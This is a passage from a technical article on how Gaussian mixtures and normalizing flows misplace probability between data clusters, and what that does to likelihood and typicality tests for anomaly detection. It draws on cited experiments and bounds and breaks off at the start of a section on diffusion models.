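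Sinkhorn-EM beat ordinary EM in simulations with known and unknown variances, and on the worm images. But each of its steps is slower, and its results also get worse when there are many clusters. When the true weights were far from equal and had to be estimated, it recovered the centres no better than EM.

### Using more components than clusters

If the fit starts with enough extra centres, every cluster will probably contain at least one. This is the coupon collector's problem, and for m equally large clusters the number of centres needed grows like m log m. With 20 clusters, 60 random centres cover all of them 36% of the time, and 117 cover them all 95% of the time.

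*A Two-round Variant of EM for Gaussian Mixtures* (2013) describes an early method of this kind. To fit k clusters, the method starts with on the order of k log k centres and runs one round of EM. It then drops the centres with very low weights and reduces the rest to k by repeatedly choosing the centre farthest from those already kept. A second round of EM gives the final fit.

Zhou and colleagues proved that explicit pruning is unnecessary in some settings. They analysed a version of gradient EM that re-optimizes the weights in every round and moves each centre by one gradient step instead of all the way to its weighted average. If the m true clusters are similar in size and the model has on the order of m log m components, this method converges from random starts to the true mixture with high probability. Each surplus component either joins a true cluster or its weight shrinks to zero.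 In their simulations with five clusters, models with 10 and 15 components recovered the true mixture, but the model with five did not.

The guarantee still assumes a fixed covariance. Engineers often use free covariances in practice, and for these the theorem does not rule out a surplus component that stays wide and covers a gap. The guarantee also requires the clusters to be separated by at least a constant times √(dn), where d is the dimension and n is the number of fitted components. With 60 components in 100 dimensions, √(dn) is about 77 standard deviations. Zhou and colleagues expect that later work can weaken this separation condition.

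Extra components also slow down the last phase of training. After 100 rounds, the two centres at 100 were still 0.07 away from the cluster centre. Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, trace the slowdown to the shape of the loss. When two components on the same cluster move apart in opposite directions, the loss rises only with the fourth power of their distance, so the gradient is almost zero near the solution. Their method alternates ordinary gradient steps with occasional long ones, which restores nearly exponential convergence.

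This slowness is mostly harmless for an anomaly test. Two components at 100 ± 0.07 have almost the same density as one at 100, and the loss from the remaining error is less than a hundred-thousandth of a nat.

### Splitting and merging components

Split-and-merge methods move a spare component directly across the gap. After EM has converged, they merge two components that cover the same data and use the freed one to split a component that fits its data badly. They then run EM again and keep the new fit if its likelihood is higher. In the worked example, this means merging the two components at 100 and splitting the one at 0. A bad optimum usually fits some of the clusters correctly, so Chen and Xi suggest setting those aside and refitting the rest.

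The hard part is finding which component to split. With fixed variance, the component at 0 is easy to spot because its data lie six standard deviations from its mean. With free variance, its mean and variance match those of its data exactly, so the engineer has to look at the shape of the data, which have two peaks along the component's widest axis.

Splitting the wide component improves the fit by only 0.74 nats per sample, but an engineer can detect the improvement by scoring both fits on the same held-out points. The two fits differ only along the first axis, so subtracting one log-density from the other cancels the variation from all other coordinates.

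## Twenty clusters in 100 dimensions: the experiment that measured the effect

Laine and Tomlin measured how much probability ordinary training misplaces when nobody looks for merged components and splits them. Their true distribution was a mixture of 20 Gaussians in 100 dimensions, with parameters drawn at random. The covariances were diagonal, so each Gaussian had its own variance on every axis and no correlation between axes.

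They then trained five models by maximum likelihood. Each model was also a mixture of 20 diagonal Gaussians, so it could have matched the true distribution exactly. The starting parameters were drawn from the same distribution as the true ones, which an engineer with real data would not know. Yet each trained model used only about 12 of its 20 components. Laine and Tomlin attribute this to poor local optima. Jin and colleagues proved that training can get stuck in such optima when a model has exactly as many components as there are clusters.

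Laine and Tomlin next took samples from all six distributions and checked which typical sets they fell in. Each column of the table is a source of samples, each row is a typical set, and the entries are percentages.

| Typical set of | True samples | Model 1 samples | Model 2 samples | Model 3 samples | Model 4 samples | Model 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 95.3 | 37.8 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
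| Model 1 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 35.1 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 38.9 |
| Model 2 | 93.2 | 69.6 | 95.0 | 80.6 | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Model 3 | 96.2 | 47.0 | 33.9 | 97.0 | 40.5 | 47.4 |
| Model 4 | 94.5 | 47.4 | 44.5 | 44.8 | 94.5 | 50.4 |
| Model 5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 39.9 | 48.9 | 38.2 | 93.9 |

In the first column, every model accepts 93% to 96% of true samples, about as many as the true typical set does, so an engineer who checks only the false-alarm rate on normal data would find nothing wrong. But the first row shows that only 34% to 43% of each model's samples are typical of the true distribution.

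Nearly all of each model's samples pass its own typicality test, so most of the misplaced ones must pass too. For example, 93.4% of Model 1's samples pass, but only 37.8% are typical of the true distribution. At least 55.6% are therefore typical of the model but not of the true distribution. Across the five models, this minimum ranges from 53% to 61%.

The likelihood test does no better than the typicality test if its cut-off is at the low-density edge of the typical set, because it then accepts everything the typicality test accepts, plus any inputs whose density is too high for the typical set.

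Model 2 accepts 69% to 81% of the other models' samples, while the other four accept 34% to 50% of samples from models other than themselves. This may be because model 2's components differ more in entropy, so it needs a wider band to accept 95% of its own samples. The other four models mostly differ in which extra regions they classify as normal, and Laine and Tomlin use these differences to build a test with several models.

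### Why true samples pass and model samples do not

A bound in the same paper helps explain why the mismatch runs in only one direction. Take a large batch of n samples from a distribution a. The probability that it falls in the typical set of another distribution b is less than

> exp(−n [D(a‖b) + h(a) − h(b) − 3ε]) + 3ε

By the definition of KL divergence, the first three terms in the square bracket equal E_a[−log b(x)] − h(b). This is how much more surprising samples from a are under b, on average, than b's own samples.

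When a is the true distribution of some clusters and b is a single Gaussian component fitted to them, the fit matches their mean and variances, so this difference is zero, as in the two-cluster example. The bound is then greater than 1 and rules nothing out.

In the other direction, a is the fitted component and b is the truth. Samples from a merged component often fall where the true density is tiny, so their average surprise is far above the true entropy. The bound then implies that nearly all large batches of model samples fall outside the true typical set, apart from the 3ε allowance. The bound does not apply directly to single samples, but they also fall outside if the same difference in surprise is large compared with the normal scatter.

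### A rough account of the two numbers

A simple calculation, which is not in Laine and Tomlin's paper, comes close to both the 12 components and the 34% to 43%. It assumes that each true cluster is captured whole by one of the 20 components, picked at random and independently for each cluster. Clusters captured by the same component are merged.

A given component fails to capture any cluster with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The expected number of components in use is therefore

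> 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

A given cluster has a component to itself if the other 19 all choose differently, which has probability

> 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38

On average, about 7.5 components each model one cluster correctly, 3.8 each cover two clusters, 1.5 cover three or more, and 7.2 are idle. Assuming the clusters have equal weights, the components that model one cluster correctly account for about 38% of the data. About 95% of their samples should be typical of the true distribution, which is 36% of all model samples. If samples from merged components are almost never typical, the total stays near 36%. The average share of typical samples over the five models was 38%.

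Independent work supports parts of this account. In the local optima that Chen and Xi described, a cluster that shares a component with other clusters is not also split between that component and another one. Assignments in high-dimensional data are also very sharp after training. Gepperth and Pfülb (2019), in *Gradient-based training of Gaussian Mixture Models for High-Dimensional Streaming Data*, fitted diagonal mixtures to seven data sets and found that the best component for a test point had, on average, between 99.3% and 99.97% of the responsibility.

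The assumption of a random choice is harder to defend. A component that starts near the middle of the data set is closer to many clusters than one that starts at the edge, so it should capture more than its share. That would leave fewer than 12.8 components in use, at least early in training. Clusters may also be too close together to be captured whole at the start. With centres drawn from a Gaussian in 100 dimensions and unit variances everywhere, the typical difference between two starting components' log-densities at a cluster centre reaches five times the noise within the cluster only when the centres are about 58 standard deviations apart. If clusters are closer than that, each may first be divided between components, and its parts may merge later or not at all.

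The five models' results are also closer together than the account predicts. If clusters merged independently at random, the share of clusters with their own component would vary from model to model by about 11 percentage points (one standard deviation). The measured shares of truth-typical samples vary by less than 4 points. With only five models this could be luck, but it suggests that chance alone did not determine which clusters merged. The account explains why heavy merging is to be expected, but the close match of the averages is weaker evidence than it looks.

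If the account is roughly right, adding components helps slowly. With 60 components for the 20 clusters, about 73% of clusters would have their own component, and an even chance of no merger at all would take about 280. This is the birthday problem, with clusters as people and components as days. Avoiding every merger is harder than covering every cluster with starting points taken from the data, because here the components can start in empty space and several clusters can share the same component. The convergence guarantee for surplus components does not apply, because it assumes a fixed covariance.

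### Points that mix coordinates from two clusters

A component with diagonal covariance can only widen along each axis separately, not along a slanted line between two cluster centres. It therefore also spreads probability in directions where the clusters do not differ, so the in-between region extends beyond the line joining the centres.

Take two equally large clusters whose centres are 12 units apart, as before, but with the distance spread evenly over 100 axes. One centre is at +0.6 on every axis and the other at −0.6. Each cluster has variance 1 on every axis. A diagonal Gaussian fitted to both has mean zero and variance 1 + 0.6² = 1.36 on every axis:

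> q(x) = N(x; 0, 1.36 I)

The two centres are opposite corners of a cube in 100 dimensions. The cube has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, all 6 units from the middle. This Gaussian gives every corner the same density, although data occur around only two of them.

A point that combines the first 50 coordinates of a point in one cluster with the other 50 of a point in the other cluster is a noisy version of a different corner. That corner is √(50 × 1.2²) ≈ 8.5 units from either true centre, and the true density there is about 35 nats lower than at a centre. With the noise included, the negative log of the true density at such points is on average 31 nats, or 4.4 standard deviations, above the true entropy. A typicality test that used the true density and accepted 95% of normal points would flag about 97% of these mixed points.

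The fitted model's log-density depends only on |x|², the squared distance from the middle. Every corner is at the same distance and the noise is the same around each, so |x|² has exactly the same distribution for mixed points as for normal ones. Both tests therefore flag mixed points exactly as often as normal data, even in large batches. By contrast, in the earlier example, where the clusters differed on one axis, in-between points deviated by half a nat, so a large enough batch could reveal them.

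This could matter for a machine with two operating states and 100 sensors. A fault that made half the sensors read as they do in one state and half as they do in the other would produce mixed points, in which every reading is ordinary and only the combination is wrong.

Points around the exact midpoint are less typical under the model than mixed points are. With unit noise on every axis, their squared length averages 100, compared with 136 for the model's own samples. Their log-density is therefore about 13 nats above the model's average, or 1.9 standard deviations, which is close to the edge of a 95% band. The typicality test flags a little under half of them for being too likely, while the likelihood test flags almost none.

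In the next table, the centres are always 12 units apart in a 100-dimensional space, and only the number of axes over which that distance is spread varies. The last column is the share of the component's samples that fall in a 95% typical set of the true two-cluster distribution.

| Axes on which the clusters differ | Fitted variance on those axes | Log-likelihood lost by merging (nats per sample) | How much too dense the noisy midpoint is (nats) | Component's samples typical of the truth |
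|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.36 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 4% |

The last column suggests that diagonal covariances account for much of the mismatch that Laine and Tomlin measured. When the clusters differ on one axis, most samples from a merged component still count as typical of the true distribution. If every merger were like that, the rough account would predict that about 84% of a model's samples were typical, not 38%. The last row is the closer comparison, because clusters with independently drawn centres differ on nearly every axis.

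The measured figures also fit this account only if the merged clusters were far enough apart to leave real gaps between them. If the centres in the last row were only 6 units apart, more than 80% of the merged component's samples would be typical of the true distribution, and the overall prediction would be about 87%.

Chen and Xi show that when the variance is fixed and equal on all axes, every fitted centre at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) lies in the linear span of the true centres. Twenty true centres span at most 20 of the 100 dimensions, so a merged component's centre stays in that smaller space. But a diagonal component that widens on all axes spreads probability well outside it.

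A component with a full covariance could learn that the 100 coordinates rise and fall together. It would widen only along the line between the clusters, and the loss from merging would drop back to 1.1 nats. It would give mixed points a log-density about 17.5 nats below average, and the typicality test would flag nearly two thirds of them. The test would still accept points near the middle of the line, so a full covariance shrinks the accepted region between the clusters but doesn't remove it.

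It also needs many more parameters. A full covariance matrix in 100 dimensions has 5,050 separate entries, and one for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 4.7 million. Gepperth and Pfülb use diagonal matrices in all their experiments because full ones need too much memory and have too many free parameters for high-dimensional data.

### How to read the 60%

About 60% of each model's samples fall outside the true typical set. This is a share of the model's *probability*, and the share of *volume* can be much larger. In the 100-axis example, the merged component's entropy is 14.7 nats higher than the true entropy of the two clusters. Its typical set therefore has about e^14.7, or 2.4 million, times the volume of the true one, so almost all of the volume that the typicality test accepts in this example lies outside the true typical set.

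The 60% is also not a miss rate, because measuring a miss rate requires anomalies, and Laine and Tomlin's table contains only samples from the truth and the models. The tests would miss most real anomalies if these resembled the models' own misplaced samples, but even with these models, both tests could catch nearly all anomalies that were far outside the range of all the clusters. For example, a faulty sensor reading 1,000 standard deviations too high is easy to detect with any of the five models.

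The true typical set can include points in the gaps between clusters, so some of the 34% to 43% of model samples that counted as typical of the true distribution may also have been between clusters. Conversely, a sample can be near a cluster but fall outside the true typical set because a component of the model has the wrong width. Measuring each sample's distance to the nearest true cluster centre, relative to that cluster's variances, would distinguish these cases better than typicality does.

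### Whether real data behave the same way

Laine and Tomlin argue that the effect should also occur in more complicated settings, because on real data a model usually cannot represent the true distribution exactly and good starting values are harder to find. Both points are reasonable, but all five of their models learned the same synthetic distribution, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is on other data. It also did not use remedies available to engineers, such as starting from a k-means solution or adding extra components.

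Gepperth and Pfülb provide the closest independent evidence on real data. Starting from random centres, they trained mixtures of 64 diagonal Gaussians by gradient descent on six image data sets and one set of spoken-letter recordings. Plain training always ended with one or a few heavily weighted components, each with the mean and variances of a large subset of the data. The other components kept their starting values and ended with almost no weight.

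The idle components never recovered because the training objective replaces the sum over components with its largest term, for numerical stability. Only the component that best fits a data point then receives a gradient, so a component that is never the best receives none. The ordinary likelihood has nearly the same problem in high dimensions, because the best component takes almost all the responsibility for each point.

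Gepperth and Pfülb solve this by annealing: they start with a smoothed objective and gradually remove the smoothing. They arrange the components on a square grid. Early in training, each data point updates the component that fits it best and that component's neighbours on the grid, so idle components move towards the data. The neighbourhood then shrinks until each point again affects only one component.

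The table compares the average log-likelihood at the end of training, in nats.

| Data set | With annealing | Without annealing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 205 | 124 | 81 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 231 | 183 | 48 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1,328 | 863 | 465 |
| Spoken letters (ISOLET) | 354 | 202 | 153 |

The differences are far larger than the 1.1 nats lost by merging on a single axis, as one would expect if each broad component covers many kinds of data that differ on hundreds of axes. An engineer who trains the mixture both ways can therefore see the failure by comparing the likelihoods. The plain run alone would give a score of 124 for the digits, with nothing to show that 205 was possible.

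Annealing did not depend much on where the centres started. Three ranges of random starting values gave nearly the same likelihood on each data set. But the components had to start narrow, because training otherwise ended in poor solutions.

Online EM, which processes the data in small batches, can fail in the same way as gradient descent. When it started without k-means, it left many components unused on the two data sets with the most dimensions. On photographs of fruit with 30,000 values each, it reached an average log-likelihood of 5,483, compared with 11,754 for annealed gradient descent.

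These results confirm that diagonal mixtures trained from random starts on real data can leave most of their components unused while a few broad ones cover large parts of the data. Gepperth and Pfülb measured likelihood and clustering quality but not anomaly detection, and the digits or garments in their data may not form clusters with empty space between them. For example, a broad component that covers two kinds of shirt may fill a region where real shirts occur.

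## Normalizing flows with a Gaussian base distribution

Normalizing flows tend to leave a thin band of probability between clusters, even though their neural networks can bend a Gaussian into very complicated shapes. The band appears because a flow makes every cluster from the same Gaussian with one continuous map. Mixtures fill the space between clusters when one component covers several of them, which can't happen in a flow because it has no components.

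To generate a sample, a flow draws a point z from its base distribution, here a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and computes x = f(z). Both f and its inverse are continuous. The density at x follows from the change-of-variables formula:

> q(x) = N(z; 0, I) / |det J(z)|, where z = f⁻¹(x)

J(z) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and |det J(z)| is the factor by which f expands a small volume around z. In logarithms,

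> −log q(x) = (d/2) log 2π + |z|²/2 + log |det J(z)|

An input can therefore have a low density because its base point z is far from the centre, or because f stretches space there.

If f sends one base point to the first cluster and another to the second, it maps the straight line between them to an unbroken path between the clusters, so some points on the line land in the gap. If the clusters are equally large, the base points that land in the gap form a layer that cuts the Gaussian in half. Points in this layer are about as likely under the base distribution as any others, so the low density in the gap must come almost entirely from f stretching the layer.

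### How steep the map has to be

A continuous invertible map cannot split one connected region into two, so a flow with a Gaussian base must put some density in the gap between clusters if the true density there is exactly zero. But a mixture of Gaussians has positive density everywhere, as the base does, so topology does not prevent a flow from mapping one to the other. Some papers still treat density in the gap as unavoidable. For example, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, write that a distribution mapped from a base with a different topology "will inevitably have undesirable high likelihood areas". Baruah (2025), in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*, explicitly corrects this argument and attributes the density in the gap to the amount of stretching instead.

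For the two clusters at ±6 we can write down an exact map. On the first axis it is

> f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(z))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and F is that of the two-cluster distribution. The other axes stay as they are. The slope of this map is the base density divided by the true density. At a cluster centre the slope is about 1.6, but at the midpoint it is e¹⁸, or about 66 million.

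No other map avoids this. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, studied models that turn Gaussian noise into data with a deterministic network, a class that includes most flows. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a map increases the distance between two points. If a map turns a standard Gaussian into two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres D apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least

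> σ exp(D² / 8σ²)

For D = 12 and σ = 1 the bound is again e¹⁸, so no map can have a smaller maximum slope than the simple map above. The bound grows very quickly with distance. Clusters at ±3 need a slope of only 90, but with centres 29 standard deviations apart, the slope would have to exceed 10⁴⁵ and the density at the midpoint would round to zero in single-precision arithmetic. At that distance, "impossible" is a fair description in practice. The bound is somewhat lower if the clusters hold unequal shares of the data, and falls to 4.4 million if one of the clusters at ±6 has only 1% of it.

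Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, had already proved a more general result without a rate. It uses the bi-Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest M ≥ 1 such that

> |z − z′| / M ≤ |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ M |z − z′|

for all pairs of base points. A large M means that f or its inverse is very steep somewhere. Suppose the base distribution and the true distribution occupy regions with different topology, such as one piece and two pieces. A sequence of maps can then bring the model arbitrarily close to the truth only if M grows without limit. A corollary covers Gaussian clusters. Their distribution occupies all of space, but it is close to one that occupies two separate pieces, so any flow that fits it well must still have a large M.

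The theorem matters most for residual flows, which limit the slope of every layer by design. The inverse of each layer has the form x + g(x), where the slope of g is at most some κ < 1, so the layer can stretch distances by at most 1/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.5, reaching a slope of 66 million takes at least 26 layers, each stretching by the maximum factor of 2 at the same place. A κ closer to 1 requires fewer layers but can make the usual random estimate of the Jacobian term much noisier. Cornish and colleagues construct an example where the variance of this estimate is infinite. They also note that earlier work used 100 to 200 layers for simple two-dimensional densities.

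Most other flows have no built-in limit, so the theorem does not rule out approximating separate clusters arbitrarily closely. But very steep maps amplify rounding errors. Single precision has a rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for numbers near 1, and a slope of 66 million would amplify that to about 4 units. Other researchers have proposed limiting the bi-Lipschitz constant to keep flows invertible in practice, but Cornish and colleagues point out that this also reduces the range of distributions a flow can fit.

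### What a limited slope leaves in the gap

Suppose that training produces a map whose slope never exceeds 100. Points on opposite sides of the gap from −3 to 3 are at least 6 units apart, so their base points are at least 0.06 apart. Everything in the base between the two sides must land in the gap. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a layer of a given thickness that divides a Gaussian holds the least probability when it is flat. Salmona and colleagues combine the two facts into a bound. For a gap of width r, a largest slope L and a model that puts probability a on one side of the gap,

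> probability in the gap ≥ Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(a)) − a

If the model puts equal probability on each side of the gap, the gap holds at least 2Φ(0.03) − 1, or about 2.4%, of the model's probability. The true share is 0.13%. The bound is the same in every dimension.

More clusters need more dividing layers, which *Normalizing Flow Sampling with Langevin Dynamics in the Latent Space* (Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais, 2023) connects to the problem of dividing a Gaussian into cells with the least boundary. For three equal cells, the best boundary is Y-shaped, and its density-weighted size is 1.5 times that of the best boundary for two. The bands between three clusters should therefore hold roughly 3.6% of the probability if the slope and gap width stay the same.

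Making the flow steeper would lower the training loss only slightly. Using a map that follows the exact one except where the slope would exceed 100 raises the loss by less than 0.03 nats per sample. Salmona and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the reverse KL divergence, but maximum likelihood does not minimize that divergence.

The density in the gap is about 0.004, which is 3.4 nats below the distribution's typical log-density. In one dimension, only about 0.5% of normal points have a density this low, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags the gap, but a test with a rate of 0.1% accepts it.

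In 100 dimensions, a deviation of 3.4 nats falls well within the typical band of ±13.9 nats, so a typicality test misses it. The table gives the results for flows that change only the first axis. The last row is for the exact map, so its values are those of the true density.

| Largest slope | Midpoint below typical log-density (nats) | Single in-between points flagged at d = 100, 95% band |
|---|---|---|
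| 100 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 13% |
| 1 million | 12.6 | 41% |
| 66 million | 16.8 | 65% |

Even at a slope of 1,000, which would leave little more probability in the gap than the true distribution does, the test is almost useless for single points. Testing points in batches helps more than it did with the single fitted Gaussian. At a slope of 100, the test catches a batch of about 17 in-between points half the time, whereas the fitted Gaussian required about 760 points.

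The bound limits the probability in the gap but not the width of the band that contains it. In the worked example, the band is as wide as the clusters. If a flow concentrated the same probability in a band a tenth as wide, the density there would be ten times higher, and the log-density would be only 1.1 nats below typical.

### Bands in trained flows

In *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows*, Stimper, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2022) fitted a real NVP with eight layers and a Gaussian base to a two-dimensional distribution with several modes. Each layer of a real NVP shifts and rescales some coordinates by amounts computed from the others. The trained model covered all the modes but joined them with a band of density, which they call a density filament.

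Coeurdoux and colleagues examined the same behaviour in both directions of the map, using a flow trained on two crescent-shaped clusters. When they mapped the true distribution back to the base, it split into two regions along a line of low density instead of forming a Gaussian. When they mapped samples from the Gaussian base forward, many landed between the crescents. They also point out that, because the training data are finite, the model cannot distinguish a region where the true density is small from one where it is zero.

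Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how the band affects likelihood scores. They trained two four-layer flows on two Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, one flow with a single Gaussian base and one with a base of two Gaussians. They then scored anomalous points drawn from a narrow Gaussian, with variance 0.01, in the middle of the gap.

| | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Normal data, one-Gaussian base | −3.25 |
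| Points in the gap, one-Gaussian base | −4.87 |
| Points in the gap, two-Gaussian base | −40.11 |

With a single Gaussian as the base, the log-density of points in the gap is on average only 1.62 nats lower than that of normal data. If log-densities within the clusters vary as they do for a two-dimensional Gaussian, about 7% of normal points have a log-density at or below the gap's average. A likelihood test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore accept a typical point in the gap, whereas any reasonable threshold would reject it with the two-Gaussian base.

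This is a toy problem with a small flow, and a larger flow would probably leave a fainter band. But it is direct evidence that, even in two dimensions, a flow trained in the usual way can give a region where data almost never occur nearly the same density as normal data.

Baruah gives more recent evidence from a different task, learning the probable values of physical parameters given a measurement. The method draws parameter values uniformly and weights each by how well it explains the measurement, so the loss still estimates the forward KL divergence. The flow was a real NVP with a Gaussian base. The KL divergence was below 0.001 nats for a target with one mode, 0.014 for two modes 12 units apart, and 0.029 for three. The plots show bridges between the modes. If the whole divergence came from misplaced probability, 0.014 nats would mean that 1.4% of the probability was misplaced.

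### Base distributions with several modes

If the base already has separate modes, the flow no longer has to pull them apart. The base modes must be far apart themselves, however. For a base of two unit Gaussians at ±a and data clusters at ±6, the slope of the exact map at the midpoint is

> e^(18 − a²/2)

With a = 3 this is still about 730,000. With a = 5 it is 245, and the map can leave the base distribution unchanged only when a = 6. This helps explain why Kamoi and Kobayashi, who also tried mixture bases on images, found that Gaussian components had to be far apart to lower the density of anomalies. They got the same effect at shorter distances with components whose tails fall off faster than a Gaussian's.

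They kept the base components fixed during training and assigned the data to components in advance, using class labels or k-means. This prevents a base component from ending up between two clusters if the assignment is right.

Schölkopf and colleagues learn the shape of the base distribution instead. Their method draws z from a Gaussian and passes it to a small network that returns an acceptance probability a(z). If z is rejected, the method draws again. The resulting base density is proportional to N(z; 0, I) a(z). The network can therefore create a gap in the base by setting a(z) close to zero there, and the flow stays invertible.

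They compared this resampled base with a Gaussian and with a mixture of 10 Gaussians on three two-dimensional targets, using a real NVP and a residual flow, each with 16 layers. The table gives the KL divergences.

| Flow and base | Two crescents | Eight Gaussians in a circle | Two rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real NVP, Gaussian | 1.83 | 0.090 | 10.7 |
| Real NVP, mixture | 1.80 | 0.060 | 10.6 |
| Real NVP, resampled | 1.77 | 0.043 | 10.4 |
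| Residual flow, Gaussian | 1.82 | 0.045 | 11.7 |
| Residual flow, mixture | 1.80 | 0.042 | 10.8 |
| Residual flow, resampled | 1.76 | 0.039 | 10.4 |

With either flow, the resampled base is best on every target and the Gaussian is worst. The absolute values for the crescents and rings are strange, because a model that fits the rings without visible artefacts cannot be 10 nats from them. Perhaps the calculation left out these targets' normalizing constants, in which case only the differences within a column are meaningful. Most of these differences are small. On the circle, replacing the real NVP's Gaussian base with the resampled one improves the result by only 0.047 nats, even though it removes the filaments from the plot. Keeping the Gaussian and switching to a residual flow improves it by almost as much.

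The real NVP trained with reverse KL still did better with the resampled base than with the Gaussian base on all three targets, for example with 0.122 against 0.167 on the circle.

Resampling is harder in high dimensions because the density includes the overall acceptance rate, which has no formula and must be estimated from random draws. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so for images Schölkopf and colleagues split the base into independent blocks of fewer than 100 dimensions. An error in the estimated rate shifts every log-density by nearly the same amount, so it should cancel in both anomaly tests if the engineer uses one estimate throughout. The split into blocks could cause a bigger problem, because two blocks with two modes each give the base four modes, and the data may have clusters for only two of them.

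Baruah tested what happens when the base has the wrong number of modes. The target had three modes in two dimensions, and the base had one, two or three Gaussian components. Besides the KL divergence, the table gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The noise floor is the distance between two samples from the target distribution.

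| Base components | KL divergence (nats) | Wasserstein distance | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.237 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.079 | 0.091 |

Using two components reduced the KL divergence but increased the Wasserstein distance. Baruah suggests that one component had to split between two modes and left probability far from both. This resembles the merged components of ordinary mixtures. But the Wasserstein distance also increases when the modes' weights are wrong, and with modes this far apart, an error of one or two percentage points would raise it by a similar amount. A three-dimensional target with non-Gaussian modes gave the same ordering.

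The final training losses of the three flows were almost identical, so an engineer could not tell from the loss alone which of them had bridges. The experiments did not include a base with more components than the target has modes, though an engineer who does not know the number of clusters would probably choose one.

### One flow per cluster

A simpler fix is to separate the clusters before training. *Piecewise Normalizing Flows* (Bevins, Handley and Gessey-Jones, 2024) divides the data with k-means and trains a separate flow with a Gaussian base on each part, so no flow has to stretch across a gap between clusters. The number of parts is chosen with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to others. The combined density is the sum of the flows' densities, weighted by cluster size, so it can still be computed exactly and quickly.

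The plots show bridges for a single flow and none for the piecewise model, but the estimated KL divergences do not show the same contrast. On the two crescents, the estimate was −0.054 ± 0.009 for the single flow and 0.004 ± 0.022 for the piecewise model. KL divergence cannot be negative, and the single flow's estimate is six standard errors below zero, so something other than sampling noise must have affected it. On the two rings, the estimates for both models were within about one standard error of zero.

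The piecewise model used less than a quarter as much computation as a single flow, where the paper measures computation as the product of training rounds, data points and network size. Its accuracy depends on the clustering algorithm. On the two rings, the KL divergence was 0.03 to 0.04 with three of the algorithms tested, but above 0.8 with spectral clustering and mini-batch k-means. If k-means puts two clusters in one part, the flow trained on that part again has to connect them with a bridge of density.

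Bevins and colleagues also tried four real tabular data sets, and the single flow had the higher average likelihood on all four, although the difference on one was within the error. They note that nothing in the literature suggests these data have several modes. Dividing the data evidently doesn't help when they have no separate clusters.

Combining several flows in every layer would be more flexible, but with I flows in each of L layers, the density becomes a sum of I^L terms. An earlier method avoided this by assigning each region of space to exactly one flow. Cornish and colleagues explain that the density then jumps at the borders between regions, which makes training difficult. The method's developers reported results only for two-dimensional data.

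### Continuously indexed flows

Cornish and colleagues replace the single map with a continuous family of maps F(z; u). The model draws z, then draws an index u from a distribution that depends on z, and computes x = F(z; u). If the usual map would send z into the gap, the model can draw an index whose map sends z to one of the clusters instead. Neighbouring base points can therefore land in different clusters without any single map being steep.

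In their experiments on tabular data, indexed residual flows with 10 layers reached higher likelihoods than ordinary residual flows with 100 layers, using about a tenth as many parameters. The method also improved flows without a slope limit, but by less for neural spline flows, which build their maps from flexible curves. Schölkopf and colleagues later compared the indexed method with their resampled base on four tabular data sets, using the same kind of flow. The indexed version did better on one data set and the resampled version on two, with gains of up to 1.2 nats over the plain flow, while neither helped on the fourth.

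The main drawback for an anomaly test is that the density no longer has a closed form. Many combinations of z and u can produce the same x, so q(x) is an integral over u. Training maximizes a lower bound on log q(x). At test time, the model estimates log q(x) by averaging over random draws of u, and the estimate approaches the true value only as the number of draws grows. With few draws, the score is noisy and, on average, too low. Calibrating the threshold with the same number of draws corrects the average error for normal data but not the noise.

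*Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (Kelly, Piedras and colleagues, 2023) surveys other ways to relax invertibility. One of them, a layer that takes absolute values, keeps the density exact for symmetric data. It folds the clusters at −6 and +6 onto each other, so the rest of the flow has to model only one cluster. This works well when the engineer knows the symmetry in advance.

Coeurdoux and colleagues change only how they draw samples from the trained flow. Their sampler uses the Jacobian to avoid regions where the map is very steep, and it produces far fewer samples in the gap. The learned density stays the same, so the likelihood and typicality tests would accept the same points as before.

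The flow's steepness might make a better anomaly test. In the worked example with slopes limited to 100, the largest stretch factor is 100 throughout the gap and about 1.6 at a cluster centre, and only about 0.3% of normal points reach 100. Unlike the log-density, this factor does not add up variation from the other axes, so in this example it would detect points in the gap in any number of dimensions. But a trained flow could also be steep inside a cluster, and finding the largest stretch factor at an input takes much more computation than computing its density.

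## Diffusion models that generate samples between modes

A flow has to split a single Gaussian into clusters with one map, which must be extremely steep in the gaps between them. A diffusion model makes the same change in many small steps. It usually generates samples from every cluster, but it still generates some between neighbouring clusters.

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to a data point and adjusts the network to predict that noise, with squared error as the loss. The noise level τ ranges from almost zero to a value large enough to hide the data completely. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often in 1,000 steps.

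Predicting the noise is equivalent to learning the score, which is the gradient of the log-density:

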